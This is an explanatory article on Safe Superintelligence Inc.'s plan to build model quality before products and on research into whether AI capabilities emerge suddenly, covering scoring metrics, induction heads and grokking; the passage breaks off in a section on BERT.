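# Building an AI model's depth before its products, and how outsiders judge claims of sudden capability gains

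## What does "depth before products" claim, and who makes the claim?

"Depth before products" is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a developer works on a model's general quality before building the chatbots, coding tools and other applications that its competitors sell. Supporters expect useful abilities to follow from that quality. In a stronger version of the claim, the abilities will arrive suddenly, once the model passes some threshold.

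Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is the clearest case of a laboratory that has chosen to show no product. Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Superintelligence is the industry's word for AI that outperforms human experts in nearly every field. In its founding statement, SSI named "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It gave a business reason for having only one, which was that product cycles would not distract the staff and short-term commercial pressure would not affect the work on safety, security or progress. The founders also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them. They did not explain how a model acquires its abilities.

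### SSI's money, and the talk of a first model

Investors have paid a great deal for this plan. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $30 billion in a $2 billion funding round the following year, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Most later accounts put the valuation at $32 billion. The company had about 20 employees at the time of the round. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's, and that it showed early promise.

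On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia joined SSI's investors. In a joint press release, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), the companies announced that SSI would get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI computers, and would increase its computing power by an order of magnitude. The Insider, a Russian news site relaying a report by The Information, wrote that the increase would take about a year. The companies did not disclose how much Nvidia invested, but a person briefed on the deal put it at $5 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*. That would bring SSI's total funding to roughly $8 billion.

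Sutskever said in the release that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia examined that research before investing, the only outside examination either company has described. Its decision to invest is some evidence for Sutskever's claim, since Nvidia employs people who can judge such work. But Nvidia also sells the machines SSI will spend the money on, and neither company has published what Nvidia saw.

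A month later there was talk of a first model. Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, had said on a podcast in early August that SSI planned a launch that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. Andrew Curran, an online AI commentator, passed on a rumour he called unverified, that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which is a model's ability to keep learning after its developers finish training it. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports all three remarks and notes that SSI had published no research in two years. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports another post, from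 an unnamed University of Toronto researcher who claimed to have used a model from a secretive company.

None of this has been confirmed, and claims about an unreleased model are worth little until outsiders have something to test. Baker named SSI but described no results, and Casado didn't say which company built the model he described. Both of their firms hold stakes in SSI. August ended without a launch, and there seem to be no news reports of one in September or October. The forecasting firm FutureSearch treated Baker's remark as significant news. But a week after the remark, it gave SSI only an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and a 42% chance of having shown nothing by the end of 2028.

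### Holding back, or releasing early

Sutskever is less committed to secrecy than the founding statement suggests. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether SSI still planned a "straight shot" at superintelligence, meaning building it without first selling weaker systems. He answered "Maybe" and gave arguments for both sides.

Sutskever's case for the straight shot is that a company in the market has to join a "rat race" and accept difficult trade-offs to keep up. Patel pressed him on money. By public estimates, OpenAI was then spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that this comparison overstates the large companies' advantage in research, because they use much of their computing power for inference (running finished models for customers). They also need engineers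 and salespeople, put research effort into product features, and split what remains among many lines of work. He added that researchers seldom need the largest computer to show that a new idea works. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors, and the researchers who introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, used no more than 64 for any experiment.

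Patel objected that people adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So a small laboratory may well find a good idea with little computing power, but it needs much more to show that the idea still works at large scale. The Nvidia deal is consistent with this. Eight months after saying that SSI had enough computing power to prove its approach, Sutskever sought ten times as much to scale it.

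Sutskever gave two reasons why SSI might drop the straight shot. The first was practical, since progress could take a long time. He forecast 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a human. The second was that the public, governments and even AI researchers cannot picture powerful AI from a description and need to see it at work. He expected that seeing its power would push governments to act and rival companies to cooperate on safety. He said that over the previous year he had come to see releasing AI incrementally and in advance as more important, and that SSI's plans might change to reflect this.

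Patel argued that products become safer when people use them, notice failures and correct them. He said this was mostly why aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago and why bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find. He doubted that anyone had ever made an engineered product safe chiefly by thinking about it beforehand. The analogy works well for weak systems, whose failures leave time for correction, but less well for a first release that is already very powerful. It therefore favours starting early, while systems are still weak. Sutskever did not dispute the need for gradual release. He said that even a straight shot would include one, and that the open question was what a company should release first.

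When asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would reveal itself. For now, SSI relies on investors rather than customers for money, as do other new labs. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories that had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of those laboratories had a commercial offering. Globes reports estimates that some of SSI's backers are pressing for progress towards a product. If so, SSI still faces commercial pressure, but from investors, who may wait longer than customers would, though not indefinitely.

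### How developers build and test a model

The stages of a language model's training help explain what "depth" could mean. The model is a neural network, in effect a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, developers feed it an enormous body of text or code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the parameters to make it better at predicting each next token. The result is a *base model*, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training*, the later stages that turn it into a usable assistant, includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

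Developers track pretraining by the *loss*, the average error in predicting the next token. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; at one quarter the loss is 1.39. Raising e to the power of L gives the perplexity, 2 and 4 in these cases, which one can read as the number of equally likely options among which the model is in effect hesitating. Loss falls in a regular way as *scale* grows, scale being the size of the training effort in parameters, data or computing power ("compute"). OpenAI has recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a gauge of progress, as the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, mentions.

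Developers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to test whether a model can repair a program or plan a journey, which loss does not show. The score depends partly on the *harness*, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during the test. It also depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show an ability it already has, through better prompts, fine-tuning, tools or more time to think. A *latent ability* is one that elicitation can bring out but ordinary use does not show.

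Sutskever also sees the damage that products do in benchmark results. In the interview with Patel, he noted that developers didn't have to choose data for pretraining, because they used all of it, but that they do have to choose which tasks a model practises in reinforcement learning. He suspects that teams take inspiration for these tasks from the benchmarks on which they want a new release to look good. He suggested that this, combined with models' poor transfer of skills from one kind of task to another, could explain why benchmark scores in 2025 were so much stronger than the models' economic effect, but he gave no measurements.

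### Three claims that travel together

The phrase "depth before products" bundles three claims, and someone can accept any of them while doubting the next:

- Developers can build the core quality of a model separately from its features.
- Useful abilities follow from that core quality.
- They follow suddenly, when the model reaches a threshold of coherence.

"Coherence" here loosely means how consistent a model's representations, answers or aims are with one another, and it has several competing measures.

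SSI's founding statement supports separating core from features only as a way to organise the company. People who have no product to maintain can spend all their time on research. That could be good management even if abilities had to be trained into a model one at a time. It could also be bad management if a threshold existed but the company ran out of money before reaching it.

In person, Sutskever argues something closer to the claim that abilities follow from a core. He told Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said today's models resemble the first, only more so. In his view, the models lack the gifted student's ability to generalise, which means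 carrying what one has learned into unfamiliar situations. He called the gap between models and people on this point "very fundamental". The story is thin evidence because it is about people. The existence of gifted students is evidence that such learners are possible, but not that anyone knows how to train one. Sutskever said he had opinions about the underlying principle but could not discuss them freely.

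He also described a more ordinary way for abilities to follow from general improvement, in which more pretraining makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. This is the best-known example of better core quality improving performance on many tasks that nobody had targeted.

He compared the finished system to a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager and quick but ignorant, who goes out and learns to be a programmer or a doctor through trial and error on the job. In that case, deployment is part of how the model acquires its skills, and the developer can build only its capacity to learn in private. The separation of core from features would then apply to that capacity but not to most of what customers pay for.

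The threshold claim is the only one that nobody at SSI seems to make. It does not appear in the founding statement or the release with Nvidia, and Sutskever's comments to Patel about strategy and scaling tend to contradict it. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he called gradualism "an inherent component of any plan". He came closest to the claim when he predicted that at some point AI "will start to feel powerful" and that companies will then become much more cautious, but that prediction is about how the people watching AI will react.

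Sutskever expects a large advance if SSI's ideas are right, but he says it depends on a method that researchers have yet to discover. A new method can improve models suddenly without a *threshold effect*, which is a change in ability that is much faster than the change in the quantity driving it and happens near a particular value of that quantity. To claim a threshold effect, a developer would have to name the quantity (compute, loss, or some measure of coherence) and say roughly where the change happens. SSI has done neither in public, so the strong form of the claim is best treated as a hypothesis to test and not attributed to Sutskever.

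### Four senses of "suddenly"

Testing it requires some care with the word "suddenly", which people use of at least four different events.

An ability can appear suddenly during training. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and an ability may be missing from one copy but reliable in another saved shortly afterwards. Only someone with access to those copies can see the change.

It can also appear suddenly across model sizes, when small finished models fail at a task and larger ones succeed. In the usage that became common in 2022, an *emergent ability* is one that smaller models lack, larger models have, and researchers can't predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. A sudden gain during training does not imply a sudden gain across sizes. A model might learn a thousand small skills, each in a moment, but if those moments are spread out, its overall performance will still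 improve smoothly.

The capabilities available to users can change in a day without any change to the model, such as when a company opens access, cuts the price, lifts a restriction or adds a tool to the harness. Secrecy makes this kind of jump larger. If SSI released what it has built since 2024, the public would see all of it at once, however slowly it was developed.

Finally, a model can suddenly become useful when steady improvement carries it past a threshold set by the task. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, and checking a model's attempt takes 20. If the model succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes the job after each failure, the expected time with the model is 20 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes. The model saves time only if p is above one third. At 30% the user loses two minutes per job, and at 36% the user saves a little under two, so an ordinary six-point improvement is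 enough to make the model worth using.

Even after an observer settles which event is at issue, the graph's horizontal axis can mislead them. Training runs differ in compute by factors of thousands, so researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. In a hypothetical example, ability A's score rises in direct proportion to compute, while ability B's rises 25 points with every tenfold increase in compute.

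| Compute (arbitrary units) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

A's score grows linearly with compute, so it is a straight line on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, it lies almost flat for three quarters of the graph and then rises sharply. B is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it makes three quarters of its gains in the first tenth of the width. Neither ability has a threshold effect. The slope on a (natural) logarithmic axis equals the slope on a linear axis multiplied by compute, dS/d(ln C) = C × dS/dC, so the logarithmic axis steepens the curve most at the right-hand edge.

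A more reliable measure of suddenness is how many times compute must multiply to take an ability from mostly absent to mostly present, because this doesn't depend on how the graph is drawn. A simple S-shaped curve is S = 1 / (1 + (C*/C)^k), where S is the score, C is compute, C* is the compute at which the score reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. On this curve, going from 10% to 90% takes 81^(1/k) times as much compute. That is 81 times as much when k = 1, which is hardly a threshold, but only three times as much when k = 4, which might be one.

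How sudden a gain looks over calendar time also depends on how fast a developer's compute budget grows. If compute grows steadily by a factor of four a year, a score on the gentle curve takes about three years to rise from 10% to 90%, and a score on the steep curve takes less than ten months. But developers don't buy compute that evenly. A laboratory that multiplies its compute by ten in one step, as SSI plans to, could raise a score on the gentle curve from 24% to 76% from one model to the next. If it published nothing in between, an outsider could not tell from the result alone which curve the score had followed.

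## When does the way of measuring create a jump?

A benchmark score can also mislead outsiders, because some ways of calculating it from a model's outputs make steady improvement look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Researchers have argued since 2022 over how many of the best-known jumps in language models arose this way.

### The jumps that started the argument

The earlier definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). On a graph of such an ability, performance stays close to chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance.

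"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gathered results on eight tasks for five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each prompt contained one or a few solved examples and a new question, and the models received no further training. Four of the tasks came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests: arithmetic on two- and three-digit numbers, spelling words from phonetic symbols, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The other four tested truthfulness, directions in a small world drawn in text, knowledge of 57 subjects (a benchmark called MMLU), and the sense a word has in its context.

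Wei and colleagues measured scale mainly in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. GPT-3's arithmetic score stayed near zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the amount used to train its 13-billion-parameter model, and then rose sharply. LaMDA's score made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, but scores were much higher at 3–5 × 10²³ FLOP.

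The word-sense task, Word in Context, is the best example of a surprise. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general type trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

However, the scale at which an ability appeared varied between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better data and design choices as possible reasons. A compute threshold therefore applies to one way of building a model, and a better way can lower it.

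The graphs also had gaps too large to show whether the rise between two points was abrupt. The Gopher family had no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold step in compute. The last step in the Chinchilla family was 66-fold, which can take a score from 11% to 89% even on the gentle S-shaped curve described earlier (k = 1).

### Ten tokens in a row

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers measured progress. They said researchers had chosen scores that make smooth progress look sudden, and had tested too few large models on too few questions to notice.

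Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The table shows this probability when L is 10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Tokens right, on average | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that a 100-question test shows no perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
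| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | practically zero |

A score that counts correct tokens rises in step with p, while a score that requires a perfect answer hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a percentage point to the perfect-answer score, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 points. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but they found that the formula reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

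The last column adds the effect of a small test, which can give a weak ability the same score as no ability at all. At p = 0.6, the model answers 0.6% of questions perfectly. On a 100-question test, it will give no perfect answers about 55% of the time and score zero. A researcher would need about 500 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one perfect answer.

This arithmetic explains the flat stretch better than it explains the steepness of the rise. For the full-answer score to climb from 11% to 90%, p has to go from 0.8 to 0.99, and the loss per token, −ln p, has to fall from 0.22 to 0.01. That is a 22-fold fall. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that loss is a power law in the number of parameters N. With positive constants c and a, the full-answer score is then

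exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

Under this formula, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes about 22^(1/a) times as many parameters. That is 22 times as many if a is 1, and nearly 480 times if a is one half. A longer answer moves the rise to larger models but does not make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. So an all-or-nothing score can hide early progress, but the later rise can be really fast only if the loss on that task is also falling fast.

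### How the mirage argument did in tests

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo drew three predictions from their account. Switching to a graded metric, which gives credit for partial success, should replace the jump with a smooth curve, even if the model's answers stay the same. A larger test should reveal small but real success rates under the strict metric. As answers get longer, the strict score should fall geometrically, while the number of wrong tokens should grow roughly in proportion to length.

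They tested these predictions on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they required exact answers, performance jumped on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance. Answer length also had the predicted effects. But with only four models, and a 26-fold gap in parameters between the largest two, this is limited evidence for either a jump or smooth improvement.

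Most of the other model families were private, so the team used published BIG-bench results. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of a jump. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a list Wei had annotated by hand fell under two metrics. Multiple Choice Grade awards a point only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and Exact String Match awards one only if the output is identical to the expected answer.

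The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench tasks use these two metrics. If most of them do, most claimed jumps will appear under those metrics whatever the cause. A test on LaMDA is more persuasive because it changed only the metric and kept the tasks and models the same. LaMDA's performance had jumped on some tasks under Multiple Choice Grade. The jumps disappeared when the team rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the true answer.

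The researchers also created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. In networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, larger versions made steadily smaller errors. But when the researchers counted only pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

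The three researchers wrote that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but that they had not shown emergent abilities to be impossible. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage was due entirely to the choice of metric.

### Jumps that remain after a change of score

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. They found that loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved across small LaMDA models even while the models' scores stayed near chance, which supports the mirage account. But when they rescored three tasks in which the model writes an answer, the jump remained under every metric BIG-bench provided for those tasks, including some that give partial credit.

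Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves turn a small change in error rate into a large change in score. Both metrics compare the wording of an answer with reference answers. In its usual form, BLEU gives zero to an answer that shares no run of four words with the reference, even if many single words match.

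Wei also observed that on three of the six tasks, the loss curve bent at about the scale where the scores began to rise. This is harder to explain by the choice of metric, because the mirage account depends on the assumption that loss falls smoothly.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the strict score but introduces a more sensitive way to measure it, called PassUntil. A model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness, until it has produced one or two correct answers or reached a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If it takes K attempts to get r correct answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. This can detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

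They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict how the largest would perform. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. This was the best of four predictions, and the others had relative errors of 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The 19% error was on Emoji Movie, a task earlier researchers had considered emergent, in which the model names a film from a string of emojis. The success rate there was only 0.26%, but an estimate within a fifth of that is still far more informative than a series of zero scores.

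For these tasks, the success rates followed roughly the same formula as before, exp(−cN^(−a)). Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster with size than the formula predicts. The other three were too hard for the smallest models to give a complete set of measurements. Wei and colleagues had classed this group of tasks as smoothly improving and Emoji Movie as emergent, so the finer measurements almost reversed the labels. The evidence is modest, since each test had 20 questions and the models were small.

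Hu and colleagues showed mathematically that requiring several steps in a task can't explain such accelerations if every step follows the formula. The easy steps improve first, and then the hardest step limits progress, so overall improvement slows relative to the formula. They suspected that the accelerations occur because a more effective mechanism inside the model takes over as models grow. A curve based on that idea fitted their data better, but they called their own test superficial.

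### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Scores on these tests also depend on how much probability the model assigns to the wrong answers.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how this happens, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. The calculation then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and counts the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

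A hypothetical question with four options shows the problem. A small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and each wrong option 1%. After rescaling, the right option has a 40% share and wins. A larger model gives the right option 4%, but it gives one wrong option 6% and the other two 1% each. The right option's share falls to 33%, and the larger model gets the question wrong even though it gave the right option twice the probability that the small model did.

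On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers as right or wrong weakened the link further. The Brier score did not restore it, because that score is also calculated from the rescaled probabilities. This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice, from the same lead author, that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. A continuous metric can change smoothly and still be hard to predict if nobody can predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

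Wei's team had seen a related pattern in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options at first moved together as the models grew. They then diverged at the scale where performance rose substantially.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average over many questions can also hide change. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the models below the jump had done on them. They used a graded score based on the correct option's share of the probability.

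As models got larger, their performance on the easiest questions improved, then got worse, then improved again. On the hardest questions, it got worse before it improved. The average stayed roughly flat while performance rose on one set and fell on the other, then began to climb at about the scale where performance on the easy questions started improving for the second time.

One of the hard questions suggests why a larger model might do worse. It asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". On average, smaller models gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four, and one of the two options they rated most likely would have been correct without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned the physics but still overlooks the negation can be more confidently wrong than one that has learned neither the physics nor how to handle negation.

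Wu and Lo found these opposing trends, to different degrees, in six tasks. Their graded score improved smoothly on the Persian questions but still rose sharply on MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic, which is direct evidence that a graded score doesn't always remove the jump. The sharp rise does not require an abrupt change in every underlying skill, because cancellation between the opposing trends could produce both the flat stretch and the sharp turn.

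They also tried to use this to forecast the jumps. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the jump, averaged the two curves, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this method predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped fit. But they located the jumps by eye and chose the form of their curves to suit patterns they had already observed. Someone forecasting before the jump would have had to guess which form to use.

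### When only a complete answer is useful

The all-or-nothing score is right for some purposes. A payment will not reach the right person if one digit of a ten-digit account number is wrong. To someone who needs the whole number, a rise from 11% to 35% in fully correct answers matters more than a rise from eight correct digits to nine, although both describe the same improvement. Hu and colleagues made a similar objection to the mirage paper, saying that a smooth substitute does not explain the sudden rise in the score people care about. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that the best metric depends on what people want, and knew of no research on whether human judgements of a model's output have thresholds of their own.

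*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group, raises the possibility that many abilities people care about are not smooth functions of per-token probability. The formula p^L assumes only one string of tokens is correct, which suits addition. But there are many ways to write a working program, and a model that writes out its reasoning can correct a mistake before giving its final answer. In those cases one wrong token need not spoil the result, so p^L predicts success poorly.

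The experiments also used models that are small or old by 2026 standards. The mirage paper's own arithmetic tests used GPT-3, the 2024 study of multiple-choice scores used models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu's largest model had 2.4 billion. A small test set has the same effect for any model, but a better metric could remove a quite different share of claimed jumps for models trained to reason at length.

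## Do neural networks change abruptly while they learn?

Researchers can avoid some measurement problems by looking inside copies of a network saved during training. In a few cases they have found a specific mechanism forming over a short stretch of training, just as an ability improved. Most of these cases come from small networks, and in one of the most famous, the network's internals change much more gradually than its performance does.

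### A circuit for repeating patterns

In a transformer, text passes through a stack of layers, each containing several *attention heads*. At every token, a head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue a pattern the text has already shown. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again:

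1. A head in an earlier layer has copied into each token some information about the token before it. The start of "Dursley" therefore carries a trace of "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for tokens that carry this trace and finds the start of "Dursley".
3. The later head raises the probability that the same token comes next.

The later head is called an *induction head*. Because it applies a rule rather than recalling stored phrases, it also works on random sequences of tokens, and the Anthropic team used such sequences to identify these heads.

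The team trained transformers of various sizes and compared the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The gap measures *in-context learning*, how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of the text. The gap was below 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near the start.

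Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve also showed a brief bump, the only time in training when loss began to fall faster. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing a repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley".

Several tests suggest that the circuit caused the improvement. One-layer models never developed it, as expected if the circuit needs two heads in sequence. The team then changed the architecture so that a head could match on a mixture of each token and the one before it, which makes the circuit's first step unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context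 learning.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved copies of each, and they did not remove heads from their full-scale models. They also acknowledged that a broader change, such as learning to combine layers at all, might have produced both the induction heads and the other gains.

A smaller experiment shows that a model can make progress before such a jump. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a transformer had to choose one of five labels, using two labelled examples in its prompt. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. First-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training, but by the end, cutting that direct connection lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

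Induction heads form in a sudden transition during training, but this does not produce a sudden change across model sizes. After the transition, Olsson's team measured about the same in-context learning gap in all their models with more than one layer. The transition also came early, about 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads are therefore poor evidence for a developer's expectation that an ability will arrive after long, patient work on a model's core.

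### Memorising first, generalising later

The delay is much longer in *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found it in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. The researchers gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

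In their best-known example, a network trained on half of all division problems modulo 97. It answered nearly all of these correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the problems it had not seen, it made little progress until 100,000 steps and did not approach perfect accuracy until nearly 1,000,000. The delay is more striking than the speed of the rise in accuracy, which took hundreds of thousands of steps. The researchers chose settings that would emphasise the delay.

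The amount of training data strongly affects how long a network takes to generalise. On a task about rearranging five objects, when 25–30% of the possible equations were available for training, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, performance on seen and unseen problems improved at closer to the same time.

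Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was computing. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After training, the network represented each number as an angle on a circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and reaching 113 completes a full turn.

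For a sum a + b, the network gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because one wave cannot clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five waves count equally, that answer scores about 1.4 in total, while the right answer scores 5.

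The team checked this account by editing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five waves severely hurt performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. They then applied the same edits to copies saved earlier in training, which gave them two *progress measures*. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five waves remain. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when only those waves are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

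| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Loss on unseen problems | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | It memorises the examples without using the five waves |
| 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | It gradually builds the wave method; excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | It sheds the memorised solution |

So the network had built most of the general method before its performance on unseen problems began to improve. Nanda's team attributed the final stage to weight decay, a training rule that pulls a network's parameters towards zero. Once the network has two solutions to the same problems, weight decay favours the one with smaller parameters. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related theory by Varma and colleagues, in which memorising and generalising circuits compete and the more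 efficient one wins. That theory also correctly predicted that a network could lose its general solution or learn it only in part.

Progress measures are more useful for explaining a jump than for predicting one. Nanda's team had to identify the five waves the finished network used before they could look for them in earlier copies, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Their measures work for one task and took a lot of manual analysis to find.

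Grokking also depends heavily on experimental conditions. Nanda's networks grokked only with weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, although the division example from Power's team used no weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which has no layers where a circuit could form. Delayed generalisation alone therefore does not show that a network has reorganised itself internally.

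### Grammar in BERT

Language is a more realistic test than clock arithmetic. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained three copies of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words in text. The copies differed only in their *random seed*, the number that sets a network's starting state and the order of its data.

The team tracked whether attention heads had specialised in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, by using the attention patterns to guess which word each word depends on. They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

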